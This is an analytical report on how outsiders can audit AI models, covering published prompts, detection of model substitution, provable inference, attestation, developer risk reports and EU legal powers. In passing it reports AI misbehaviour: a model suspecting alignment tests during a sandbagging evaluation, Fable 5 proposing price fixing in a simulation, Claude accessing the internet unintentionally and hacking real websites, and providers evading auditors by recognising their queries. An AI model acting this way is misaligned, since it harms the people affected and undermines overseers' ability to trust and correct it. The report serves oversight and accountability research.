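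xAI publishes prompts for its chat assistant and its bot on X, though the July incident showed that the collection could be incomplete. When The Verge compared companies in May 2025, it found that xAI and Anthropic were "two of the only major AI companies" to have made their prompts public, according to a repost titled *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts*. OpenAI and Google had no comparable public collection for ChatGPT and Gemini at that time.

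Anthropic gives the most detail on routing and classifiers. It lists the subjects that trigger a switch to another model, names that model and labels each reply with the model that wrote it. API customers get a refusal with a reason unless they have set up a switch themselves. OpenAI describes the purpose of its safety router and cybersecurity checks and reports safeguard test results in system cards. Google tells developers who use its API about content filters, some of which they can adjust, but this information covers little of how the Gemini app screens or routes an ordinary person's message. When xAI explained a faulty update in July 2025, it gave no general account of the code between a post on X and Grok's reply.

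Outsiders can test a published prompt by checking whether the product follows it. Willison keeps copies of Anthropic's prompts in a form that highlights every change. When Fable 5.1 came out, his copies showed a long new section on copyright, which Anthropic had added within days of reports that two music publishers were suing it. In one example from that section, a parent asks for a birthday banner with a fast blue hedgehog, and Claude is supposed to offer a skateboarding axolotl instead. Willison made the same request and was offered the same axolotl in almost the same words. That match is hard to explain unless the published text was in use.

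Proving that a published prompt is complete is harder. The new prompt no longer mentioned a tool that lets Claude end an abusive conversation, yet Fable 5.1 described detailed rules for using it. It attributed the rules to text that the software adds for particular features and that Anthropic doesn't publish. Models sometimes invent such explanations, so its answer is weaker evidence than the axolotl. Unpublished instructions are still the most likely source of the rules.

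A product's response to a request for its system prompt can be ambiguous. In July 2025 a user reported that Grok 4 Heavy, xAI's most expensive version, would not display its system prompt. Willison at first thought the restriction was deliberate, then added that it might be a display fault, or that Heavy might have been searching for the ordinary version's prompt. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right without more information from xAI.

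### Reasons for secrecy

The best reason to keep classifiers secret is that attackers could use the details. Someone who knows exactly what triggers a block can look for harmful requests that won't trigger it. This is a good reason to withhold thresholds and training examples, but a much weaker reason to hide that a classifier exists or has just acted. Anthropic now tells users both without publishing the thresholds.

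Companies also want to keep information from competitors, who could reuse a carefully tuned system prompt or train on raw reasoning. In the Fable 5 case, Anthropic presented a competitive restriction as a safety measure because it worried about speeding up developers with weaker safeguards. Jeremy Howard, head of the research group Fast AI, replied that Anthropic would keep using its best model for the same research while hindering others, which would concentrate power. The safety concern and Howard's criticism can both be valid, and outsiders have little evidence for deciding whether safety or competition mattered more to Anthropic.

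Developers can show these details to auditors in confidence, as they can with embedded evaluators, and this addresses much of the case for secrecy. Charnock and colleagues note that inspectors in other industries read sensitive documents in supervised rooms. OpenAI has given METR and Apollo Research raw reasoning from its models since GPT-5.

An outsider who saw only GPT-5.5's answers, without access to its reasoning, would have found the result of one of Apollo's tests more reassuring than it was. Apollo gave the model a scenario in which a high score might cause OpenAI to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, so its answers gave no sign of sandbagging. But its reasoning contained at least moderate signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of the samples, and in none of the comparison runs.

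Telling an auditor about a safeguard in confidence doesn't help a customer who receives an answer weakened by it. The customer needs a notice in the product to know that the safeguard affected their work.

### Auditing the weights or the product alone

An auditor who had only the weights of Mythos 5 would overestimate what the public can do with Fable 5. Mythos 5 averaged 10.75 on ExploitBench, compared with 5.56 for Opus 4.8. Fable 5's safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts at the same test, and the app sends flagged requests to Opus. Anthropic concludes that Fable 5 gives hackers no more help than Opus 4.8 does. This is probably about right, but Anthropic published no separate score for Fable 5, and the safeguards took an average of 27 turns to flag an attempt. The stronger model may have made some progress by then.

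The same auditor would also find problems that many users never encounter. Anthropic reports that the model's responses to people discussing suicide and self-harm had become worse in some respects, and that changes to the claude.ai system prompt largely corrected this. Testing the weights without that prompt would therefore make the app look more dangerous than it is.

A test of the app would not reveal the weakness. Anthropic's prompt updates correct it there but don't apply to the API, so a company that builds a counselling service on the model has to write its own instructions. If the company relied on an audit of claude.ai, it might not know it needed them.

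An auditor who can test only the product would also underestimate what the model can do for someone who gets round the safeguards, steals the weights or belongs to a vetted group. GPT-6 Astra's results under ordinary safeguards and in the setting for vetted defenders showed that this gap can be very large. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests in which Fable 5 had an overall pass rate of 22.0% and GPT-5.5 had 24.0%. Nobody could tell from those numbers which model was more capable, because Fable 5's score included the effect of its classifiers.

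Product tests reveal more about the model when no safeguard intervenes. The testing company Andon Labs had Fable 5 run a simulated vending-machine business against other models. Fable 5 proposed fixing prices, although it had called this "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation" in its reasoning. No request fell back to Opus during the test, so the behaviour came from the Mythos 5 weights. Andon Labs could rule out a switch because Anthropic reported each one. Without such reports, an auditor has to record the date, the platform and the type of account, and repeat the test often enough to notice unannounced changes.

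## Whether the inspected model is the one in use

An audit describes one set of weights at the time of the test. A month later, the service may use the same name for a newer checkpoint, a variant tuned for another purpose, or a quantised copy, which stores each weight less precisely to save memory (for example, in 8 bits instead of 16). Even a careful audit may then describe a model that is no longer in use.

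Cai, Shi and colleagues explain in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that providers may make such changes to cut costs or to cope with heavy demand. According to Song's *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a provider can also save money by skipping some of the model's layers, dropping the early part of a long conversation or reusing an old answer to a similar question. A customer would rarely notice any of this from a single reply.

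### Llama 4 on LMArena

On the website LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, people compare replies from two anonymous models and vote for the better one, and the site turns the votes into ratings. Meta released the weights of Llama 4 Maverick in April 2025 and said in its announcement, which Willison reproduces, that an "experimental chat version" had scored 1417 on LMArena. The public could not download that version.

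In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena said that Meta "should have made it clearer" that this was a customised model. The site published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which The Decoder reports that the experimental version wrote long, heavily formatted replies with many emoticons. When LMArena tested the public version, several older models, including GPT-4o, beat it.

Meta replied that it experimented with many versions, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it was curious to see what developers would do with the open model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* calls this answer somewhat evasive, but points out that the site's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions and that Meta had put "Experimental" in the model's name. Meta had not exactly hidden the difference, but a developer who saw the rating and downloaded Maverick would have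 got a different model from the one that was rated. Outsiders could measure the difference between the two models only because the ordinary version's weights were public.

The problem went beyond one model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had privately tested 27 variants on the site in the month before the release. The site let some companies do this without publishing every score, and nothing guaranteed that the version on the leaderboard matched the one available through a company's API. Choosing the best of many variants also inflates a rating through luck. If all 27 were equally good and each rating had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high on average. Some of the researchers work for Cohere, which had models on the leaderboard and thought the site showed them to voters too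 rarely. That is a reason to read their criticism of the site's policies with some care, but it hardly affects the count of variants.

### Comparing a service with a reference copy

An auditor who has a trusted copy of a model can test whether a service gives the same kinds of answers. Suppose the copy answers 40% of a set of borderline medical questions and refuses the rest, while a cheaper substitute would answer 30%. The number of queries the auditor has to send to each model is

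n = [1.96 √(2p̄(1 − p̄)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂))]² / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two answer rates, 0.4 and 0.3, and p̄ is their average, 0.35. The 1.96 limits false alarms to 5% of tests on a service that runs the inspected model, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. The result is about 356 queries to each model.

A provider can make a substitute model much harder to detect by using it for only some requests. If it handles a fifth of them, the service's answer rate is 38%, and the auditor has to detect a gap of two percentage points instead of ten.

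| Requests that go to the substitute | Answer rate the auditor sees | Queries needed to each model |
|---|---|---|
| All | 30% | 356 |
| Half | 35% | about 1,470 |
| A fifth | 38% | about 9,300 |
| A tenth | 39% | about 37,500 |

The full text of a reply contains more information than whether the model answered. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, use it by sending the same prompts to the service and the reference copy several times and counting the positions at which two replies to a prompt have the same token or character. They then calculate

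distance = (average matches between two reference replies) + (average matches between two service replies) − 2 × (average matches between one of each)

Suppose a prompt can be answered only "yes" or "no", and the reference model outputs "yes" 80% of the time and the service 50%. Two reference replies match with probability 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, two service replies with probability 0.5, and one of each with probability 0.5. The distance is 0.68 + 0.5 − 2 × 0.5 = 0.18. It would be zero if both models output "yes" equally often. Small samples rarely give exactly zero even then, so the auditor also shuffles the replies between the two groups many times and raises an alarm only if few shuffles produce a distance as large as the original grouping did.

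In simulations with 25 prompts and an average of ten replies to each, the test caught quantised or watermarked models a median of 77.4% of the time. Gao and colleagues then used it, for less than a dollar per audit, on 31 commercial services that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven of them, including every service tested from the AI search company Perplexity, gave answers that differed detectably from those of Meta's published weights.

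An alarm shows that something differs but not why. The provider may have swapped or compressed the model, or may have a bug in the software that picks tokens. One of the three researchers, Percy Liang, co-founded Together AI, whose services all passed. The paper discloses this, and the code is public, so a sceptic can repeat the test.

Later results were less encouraging. When Cai and colleagues mixed replies from a quantised model into those from the original, the test did no better than chance once a fifth of the replies came from the quantised one. Other methods failed even without mixing. Classifiers trained to tell a quantised model's writing from the original's were right about half the time, no better than guessing. Benchmark scores barely changed, with one quantised version of Llama 3 70B scoring 77.8 on a general knowledge test, compared with 78.2 for the original. Such a small change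 may not matter for ordinary use, but a copy that does as well on general knowledge could still behave differently on a safety test, and these scores wouldn't show it.

Honest services also differ from each other. Cai and colleagues turned off random token selection and compared commercial services with their own copies of two small models. Over 100 prompts, the replies never matched exactly, probably because of differences in software and rounding. A test that is too strict will therefore produce false alarms for honest providers. *API-TAIL* (October 2026) presents a method that allows for the different ways in which honest companies run a model. It reports false alarms in at most 6.9% of tests on each of 26 honest services. In 13 of 16 settings, the method detected substitution at least 69% of the time when it affected a tenth of requests. This is a large improvement, though both models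 it checked have open weights.

### When only the developer has a copy

Anyone can download Llama and use it as the reference copy for checking which model is in use. For a closed model, only the developer can supply that copy, which doesn't help an auditor who suspects the developer.

The tests can still catch resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) used Gao and colleagues' method to compare "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to offer closed models, with the developer's own API. One reseller's "GPT-5" and "GPT-4o-mini" both gave answers distinguishable from OpenAI's on two sets of exam questions. According to the study, passing would not certify a reseller, because the test covers only the prompts in the sample. The study also assumes that OpenAI's own service is genuine.

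An evaluator who tested a closed model before its release could save the replies and later compare them with the public product's. Gao and colleagues suggest using their method to detect changes over time, and it would work here without further help from the developer. But the test could also detect a change caused by a new system prompt, a new safety filter, or training that has little to do with the audit. When Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on computer code, for example, the test detected a change in how the model continued Wikipedia paragraphs.

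A dishonest provider can also try to recognise the auditor's queries. Cai and colleagues describe how it could compare incoming prompts with known benchmarks, sending matches to the real model and everything else to the cheap one. Suppose the provider in the medical example uses the substitute for all its customers but recognises 80% of the auditor's queries. The auditor sees an answer rate of 38% and again needs about 9,300 queries. If the provider recognises every query, no number is enough. Goyal and colleagues review theoretical work on audited parties that manipulate their answers in this way, and conclude that auditors have to test whether the evidence is faithful. In their experiment with swapped answers, described earlier, access to a model's internals helped. Auditors without that access can use ordinary accounts and realistic prompts, but they can't be sure that the provider hasn't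 identified them.

### Proving which model answered

Cryptography offers a way to check a reply that works even if the provider knows who is asking. It has four steps:

1. The provider divides the weights into blocks and computes a hash of each, a short number that works as a fingerprint. It then hashes the fingerprints together in pairs, and the results in pairs, until a single number remains. It publishes this number as its commitment. Changing any weight would change the number, and nobody has a practical way to find different weights that give the same one.
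2. The auditor confirms that the commitment covers the weights under test, either by recomputing it from the file or by requiring a proof with each test reply.
3. When a customer sends a prompt, the provider runs the model, records the intermediate results and commits to that record too. It then produces a proof that every step in the record follows from the prompt, the committed weights and the earlier steps.
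4. The customer's computer checks the proof against the prompt, the reply and the published commitment. It doesn't need the weights.

A proof can be much shorter than the calculation because random numbers let the customer check many steps at once. Let e₁ be the difference between the recorded result of the first step and the correct result, e₂ the same for the second, and so on. In an honest record they are all zero. In simplified form, the proof shows that

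r₁e₁ + r₂e₂ + … + rₙeₙ = 0

The r's are random numbers fixed only after the provider has committed to the record, so the provider can't choose errors that cancel out. The proof system in Solberg (2026), *Sable*, does its arithmetic with remainders after division by a prime number of about 2.1 billion. If the r's were drawn from that range, a record with even one wrong step would pass about once in 2.1 billion attempts. Sable actually draws them from a far larger range. Further techniques let the customer's computer check the sum without calculating all the e's.

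Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presented FlashProve, a system of this kind, on 2 November. The company's researchers built it with collaborators at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare. Its proofs keep the weights secret, so a developer could use it for a closed model. The published test used Llama 4 Maverick.

Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*, reports FlashProve's main resource requirements. Committing to the weights takes about 39 minutes, and one commitment covers roughly 16 million requests. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor checks it in 17 to 21 seconds. Producing proofs takes about 72 times the GPU time of running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

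This is still rapid progress. The Chinese technology outlet 智东西 (2026) reports in *17秒验明AI“真身”！Anthropic开源可证明推理系统，能抓模型调包* that an earlier system, VerInf, needed about 14.3 hours to prove a 1,000-token calculation with the same model and produced a 93.6-gigabyte proof. The two tests used different hardware and proved somewhat different things, so the times are only roughly comparable.

Few companies would accept using 72 times as much GPU time to prove every reply. But a provider could commit to each reply when sending it and prove only those that an outsider later picks at random. Proving one reply in a thousand would add about 7% to GPU time. If a tenth of the replies came from another model, the chance of n random checks including at least one of those replies would be 1 − 0.9ⁿ, which reaches 99% at 44 checks. The statistical test in the table needed tens of thousands of queries and would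 have missed the same substitution a fifth of the time.

That calculation assumes that an honest provider can always produce a proof, and with FlashProve it may not be able to. The proof covers a version of the model that uses whole-number arithmetic, while commercial services use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds differently on different machines. Solberg notes that the most likely next token differs between the two versions at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. A company could serve the whole-number version to its customers, but that is a slightly different model, and the auditor should then test that one.

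By default, FlashProve also checks only one token, the most likely continuation of the text so far. According to Solberg, it does not check random token selection, and a reply that the provider has cut short passes as a complete one. Sable checks the whole reply, including the random choices and the point at which it stops. But its proofs leak information about the weights, and about 20,000 proofs are enough to reveal a closed model, so for now Sable suits open-weight models. Solberg works on a competing system and has an interest in these comparisons, though Sable's limits are set out just as plainly.

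Song, an independent researcher, instead proves a random sample of the steps in the ordinary floating-point calculation. If a fraction σ of the work is wrong, k samples catch it with probability 1 − (1 − σ)ᵏ. With half of the work wrong, 20 samples would miss it about once in a million attempts. The drawback is that, with the default threshold of one half, a provider could skip just under half of the computation in every reply and still pass. Lowering the threshold to a tenth means a proof takes about 6.6 times as much computation. The method is also at an early stage, and one proof for a very small model, with 0.6 billion parameters, took 450 seconds of GPU time.

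Software errors could undermine any of these guarantees. Anthropic's team proved the central properties of FlashProve's protocol in Lean, a language in which a computer checks each step. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all describe the same system. The program that produces proofs has had no such checking, but this matters less because customers rely on the program that checks proofs. The team wrote a second checker in Lean, and it agreed with the first on every test.

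### Attestation by secure hardware

Secure hardware can do a similar job far more cheaply. The sealed enclaves that could protect a developer's weights during an evaluation can also report what they are running:

1. The chip maker builds a secret signing key into each chip.
2. When the server starts, the hardware computes fingerprints of the software and the weights that it loads.
3. A customer sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the fingerprints. The random number prevents the provider from replaying an old report.
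4. The customer checks the signature with the chip maker's public key and compares the fingerprints with those of the model that the auditor examined.

Cai and colleagues measured the slowdown by running a small Llama model on one NVIDIA H100 chip. The secure mode reduced tokens per second by less than 3% with 64 requests at a time and by about 15% with a single request. A busy provider would mostly see the smaller reduction, so the slowdown is not the main obstacle.

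Customers still have to trust the chip maker's keys and software, and the chip's resistance to attacks by a provider with physical access to it. They also need to know what the software behind a fingerprint does, which is difficult to find out if the provider keeps that software secret. Song adds that this kind of attestation works only on particular chips, which do not include Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium. Anthropic runs Claude on both, as well as on NVIDIA and AMD chips, according to a company presentation that Willison transcribed. Attestation on the NVIDIA machines alone would therefore leave much of the service unchecked. Anthropic has studied servers whose trustworthiness can be verified, in work on what it calls confidential inference, but one of its main reasons was to protect the weights from theft.

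A regulator that holds a copy of the weights can use a less demanding method, *TOPLOC*. The provider sends a compact fingerprint of the activations behind a reply, and the regulator repeats the calculation and compares the results. In its published tests, the method caught every change of model, prompt or precision without a false alarm. Members of the public can't use it on a closed model because they don't have the weights.

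### What a proof of identity leaves open

All these methods establish which weights produced a reply, but not whether the model is honest or safe. A model with a hidden objective would pass every check if it was the one the provider had committed to. The proof is therefore about as useful as the audit of the committed weights.

How much of the software around the model a proof covers depends on the proof's design. In Song's version, the commitment includes the hidden system prompt and the rules for choosing tokens, so a provider could not quietly replace them. The commitment does not cover separate safety classifiers, summaries of the model's reasoning or whether what an outside tool returns is true. A provider could commit separately to the screening and summarising models, but each would need its own proofs.

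Even so, such proofs would have helped in some of the cases from the last section. A customer whose request went to a different model would have received a proof that didn't match the expected commitment. Anthropic's original plan to weaken some of Fable 5's answers by altering its activations would also have caused a mismatch, unless the company had included the alteration in its commitment. A proof would not have prevented the bug that made Claude Code lose its earlier reasoning, since the model correctly processed the text it received.

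Developers also update their models often, and every update to the weights needs a new commitment. Customers would then know that the audited version had been replaced, which they often can't tell today. They still wouldn't know whether the change was a minor repair or affected something the auditor had tested. To find out, they would need someone to examine the new weights or the developer to explain what it changed.

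## What developers report about their own models

Few outsiders can examine a closed model's weights or work in the developer's offices, so for most questions about the model they rely on what the developer writes, mainly in system cards, safety frameworks and risk reports. Customers who learn that a model has changed, for example, usually depend on the developer to tell them what is different.

### System cards, frameworks and risk reports

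Developers normally publish a system card with a new model, describing their tests of its abilities and behaviour and the safeguards around it. A safety framework is a policy, written in advance, that sets thresholds for dangerous abilities and commits the developer to stronger precautions if a model crosses one. In a risk report, a developer estimates how much danger its models pose at a given date and argues for that estimate. The report can include models that are never released and may never get a system card.

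Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) makes eight main claims in its argument about misalignment (roughly, models acting in ways their makers would object to). One is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert abilities, and another is that harm from known misalignment will probably be low. Anthropic sets out evidence for each claim and then lists limitations, such as that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. The report also includes a review of the argument by Claude. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, one concern in that review is that a company that knows how it will measure alignment may end up training its models to do well on the measure. The concern is fair, but the review is not an outside check because Anthropic makes Claude.

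The developer chooses which dangers to assess, which tests to run and how to describe the results. For example, Anthropic left cyberattacks out of its main threat models. Mowshowitz finds the omission odd, though he understands the reasoning that such attacks may not be catastrophic enough on their own.

The developer can also reword its thresholds. Anthropic's August report contains new versions of two, one for AI that automates AI research and one for novel biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz thinks the first is harder to follow but acceptable. The second now covers only whether a model can replace scarce human experts, which leaves out other ways it might help someone make these weapons. Outsiders can't hold a company very firmly to a threshold it can redefine when a model gets close, though some rewording is reasonable, because a company that could never relax a rule would write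 only weak ones.

### Checks on the text

Some system cards include passages by outside evaluators. METR (2026) drafted a summary of its own assessment for the Claude Mythos 5.1 card, Anthropic had a chance to edit it, and METR approved the final wording. METR relied mostly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. It also ran a few tests of its own over ten business days, half the minimum that the EU's code of practice considers appropriate for most evaluations.

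Outside reviews can also lead a company to correct a report. METR (2026) reviewed two versions of Anthropic's report on the risk that Claude Opus 4.6 would sabotage the company's work, one from 11 February and a revision it received on 3 March. METR agreed that the risk was very low, but doubted that Anthropic's alignment tests were sensitive enough and pointed to minor misbehaviour the tests had missed.

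Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the company's board, could have requested an external review of the August report. Mowshowitz notes that it had not done so and thinks it should next time. METR later reviewed two sections under its own agreements with Anthropic.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

Researchers at Stanford and other universities have tried to measure how much developers disclose. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators covering how a company built its main model, the model itself, and the model's use after release. A company gets one point for each indicator on which its disclosure is specific enough.

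The average was 40.69, and the scores fell into three groups.

| Companies | Average score |
|---|---|
| IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored highest, with 95, while xAI and Midjourney got 14 each. Publishing weights did not guarantee a good score. DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba, three of the most influential open-weight developers, averaged only 30.

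The average had been 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Between 2024 and 2025 Mistral lost 37 points, Meta 29, OpenAI 14, Google 6, Anthropic 5 and Amazon 2. The researchers had changed the indicators and made several of them stricter, so the drops don't necessarily mean that companies became that much more secretive. But some companies did withdraw information. In 2024 AI21 Labs, one of the top scorers, disclosed how much computing power it had used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

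Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute, how people use the models and how the models affect the economy. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported. This weakens system cards in particular, since a model may do well on a test because the questions were in its training data.

The first indicator in Stanford CRFM's *OpenAI Transparency Report* asks which methods, from a short list, the company used to acquire its data. OpenAI answered that it had trained its o3 model on diverse datasets, "including" public information from the internet, information from partners, and information from users and human trainers. The scorers gave this answer no points because the exact methods were unclear. It names several sources, but "including" leaves room for others, and OpenAI did not say whether it used text generated by other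 models, one of the methods on the list. Across all 29 indicators on data and compute, OpenAI got one point, for naming its web crawler and explaining how site owners can block it.

The Index measures whether a company has made a specific statement, which could still be false. The scores also depend on how much effort a company puts in. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) records that seven companies wrote their own reports, while the researchers had to compile the other six, including Anthropic's. Companies that wrote their own scored considerably higher. The results are also getting old. The researchers scored Anthropic on Claude 4 and xAI on Grok 3, and the December 2025 edition is still the latest on the home page of Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025).

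### Two outside readings of Anthropic's evidence

METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports check whether the evidence supports the conclusion, which the Index can't do. The first of the two reviews on automated research covered the February 2026 report, in which Anthropic concluded that there was a very low risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a weaker model, automating research in any field.

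Most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work had saturated, meaning that its models scored too close to the top for the tests to measure further progress. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, Anthropic therefore relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR (2026) judged this inadequate because the sample was small, the questions were too coarse, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer to one question as negative, which affected about 6% of the answers to that question.

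METR agreed with Anthropic's conclusion because of evidence that emerged after the model's release, including METR's own tests and the absence of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. It wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. So the conclusion was probably right, but Anthropic's report did not give readers good enough reason to believe it. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked how much AI might speed up AI research before automating it completely.

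That speed-up became the main issue in the August report. Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low, but a blog post on the cybersecurity implications, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), observes that the company was noticeably less confident of this than in its previous report because its best task-based tests had saturated. The public version put the speed-up below a factor of two, while the private version allowed that it might be higher. Brinsa adds that Anthropic thought its central estimate, just under two, was more likely too high than too low.

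METR had the private version and the unpublished data from its eleven-week study, though Anthropic redacted much of that evidence from what METR published. In November, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

Both readings seem defensible. Anthropic's best guess was below two, and it had some reason to think the error ran in its favour. But METR calculated 1.97 from one of Anthropic's indicators, and the gap between that and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any such estimate. Agreement that the risk was low doesn't settle the matter, since an early warning should come before the risk is high.

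The more serious problem was that the public wording gave no sign of Anthropic's own doubt. Readers could not have discovered this from the public text, and METR could point it out only because Anthropic had shared the private version.

Ajeya Cotra of METR later went further, saying that Anthropic appears to have crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration" (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, where RSI means recursive self-improvement, or AI improving AI). Cotra based this on METR's November study, which included data up to late October, so the view is weaker evidence about the July models.

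### Bad news that only the developer could find

Anthropic's August report also provides the best argument for taking such documents seriously, because it discloses a failure in the company's own safeguards. *Anthropic Risk Report* (Constantin, 2026) describes how, from May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers that should stop Claude from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on the platforms where contractors rate and test the company's models. About 50,000 people had access, and they produced roughly 133 million exchanges. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but often without screening that could have stopped someone with dangerous intentions.

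The cause was a software setting meant only for internal use. It turned off logging as well as blocking, so there was no record of suspicious requests to review. After discovering the fault, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 search everything people had typed on the platforms during those months. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk, and all but 62 came from Anthropic's own teams or from deliberate tests of the safeguards.

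Anthropic disclosed that a fault had affected the whole platform for eleven months and that the logs were missing, and it lowered its earlier assessment of its safeguards. A contractor might have noticed Claude answering a question it should have refused, but an outsider probably could not have discovered the extent of the fault or the missing logs. Anthropic also disclosed Model 2, an internal model somewhat more capable than Mythos 5 that it does not plan to release. Mowshowitz had been sceptical of risk reports but changed position because Anthropic revealed so much that it did not have to, some of it alarming.

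These disclosures are evidence of candour, but they don't prove that the report is complete. Mowshowitz's favourable view explicitly assumes that Anthropic is not "silently omitting the worst of it". A company could admit several embarrassing mistakes and leave out a worse one, and its report would look much the same to readers.

The classifier fault also shows that even an honest developer can publish an inaccurate report. Anthropic's February assessment was wrong because the classifiers had been off for about nine months when it was published, and the company apparently had not noticed.

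Mowshowitz makes a related objection to Anthropic's argument that its monitoring would probably catch a seriously misaligned model. In one set of tests, Claude had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times, and in three incidents it hacked real websites. Anthropic did not notice until it reviewed old tests after the events at OpenAI. This is a good reason to want more than the company's assurance, though it doesn't prove that the monitoring of ordinary internal use is equally poor.

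Other claims are difficult to check even when the developer is open about the problem. Anthropic attributed the large jump in ability that came with Claude Mythos Preview to human research, not to help from AI. Its most direct evidence was interviews with the people who had made the advance, which it acknowledged was also the evidence it could least substantiate in public because the details were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information, but everyone else had to judge the claim without it. Similarly, Mowshowitz found several of the August report's claims about how training affects alignment hard for an outsider to evaluate.

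Readers can reasonably trust a company's damaging admissions more than its reassurances, since it has little reason to invent the admissions. Reassurances deserve more trust when someone outside the company has seen the evidence or can repeat the test.

### Promises to the White House

Companies also report on whether they have kept their promises. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examines eight commitments that seven companies made in July 2023 and another eight companies made that September. The companies promised to make sure their products were safe before release, protect their models and systems, and earn the public's trust.

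The July commitments covered only models more powerful overall than the industry frontier at the time. Usually, only the developer could compare an unreleased model with that frontier, so outsiders could not tell whether the commitments applied to it.

Compliance is also hard to judge from public evidence. A company that tightened its security without disclosing it can look the same as one that did nothing, and a company that describes its security in detail may overstate how good it is. The companies said they intended to follow the White House commitments until regulations covering the same issues came into force.

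## What the law can compel developers to show

The White House commitments were meant to last until regulations on the same issues came into force, and some of those regulations now exist. They give a few outsiders the power to demand information that a developer would rather withhold, which no contracted evaluator can do. The table shows how far each power extends and whether anyone had used it by early December 2026.

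| Power | Used so far? | Reaches weights or activations? | Who can carry it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission: request documents (AI Act, Article 91) | Yes, since August 2026 | No | An office of over 140 people |
| European Commission: evaluate a model (AI Act, Article 92) | Not on OpenAI or Anthropic | Yes | The same office, plus outside experts |
| California: incident reports and published documents (SB 53) | In force, but did not cover the Hugging Face attack | No | State officials who receive reports but do not test models |
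| New York: the same kind of duties (RAISE Act) | No, it starts in January 2027 | No | A new state office |
| US federal testing centre | Has no power to compel | Only if the developer agrees | A small staff on $10 million a year |
| Courts: evidence in a lawsuit | Yes, for training data and chat logs | Possible, if relevant to the case | The parties' lawyers and experts |

### The European Commission's powers

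The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models, with extra duties for the most advanced ones, which could cause harm on a large scale ("systemic risk"). The Commission's AI Office has enforced these rules since 2 August 2026. It can go deeper in stages:

1. It can hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer about internal tests and safeguards.
2. It can request documents and information. As the European Commission explains in *Article 91*, a page of its online guide to the Act, the request has to state its legal basis, its purpose, the information required and a deadline.
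3. It can evaluate the model itself, after consulting a board of member states' representatives. The European Commission's *Article 92* gives two grounds for this. Either the documents were not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or the AI Office wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.
4. For that evaluation, the Commission can request access through APIs or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code", and it can fine a developer that refuses.

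The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which sets detailed rules for applying Article 92, lets the Commission ask for a model's weights, its source code, the infrastructure that hosts it, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while the model is running. Article 92 itself does not mention weights. The Commission can ask for all the access an employee has, which on paper is deeper than OpenAI or Anthropic has announced for any embedded evaluator. This access would cover most of the methods that worked in the auditing experiments, including fine-tuning and editing a chain of thought.

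A developer might object that rules for applying Article 92 can't extend the article to weights. The Commission could reply that the article names source code only as an example of technical means. This reading seems more natural, but the question will matter only if the Commission asks for weights and a developer refuses.

The Commission can also make the developer turn off logging of the evaluators' activity, which makes it harder for a dishonest developer to recognise their queries. This is only a partial remedy if the model stays on the developer's servers, because the evaluators then have to confirm that the logging is off.

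Outside experts can carry out the evaluation. When judging their independence, the Commission must consider any contracts they have had with the developer or any other over at least the previous 12 months. METR, Apollo Research and Transluce all made agreements with developers in 2026, so this rule could count against some of the most experienced evaluators, though it does not automatically exclude them. The Commission can also directly appoint evaluators from the scientific panel, whose 60 members are mostly academics.

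Experts must keep what they learn confidential, and the Commission may not normally disclose business secrets. The Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) reproduces the rules for proceedings that may end in a fine. These rules let the Commission make a developer justify each claim of secrecy, supply a version without the secrets and briefly describe every passage it removed. The Commission can then publish material over the developer's objection if it decides that the material isn't secret or that there is an overriding interest in disclosure. In METR's study of Anthropic, by contrast, Anthropic decided what to redact.

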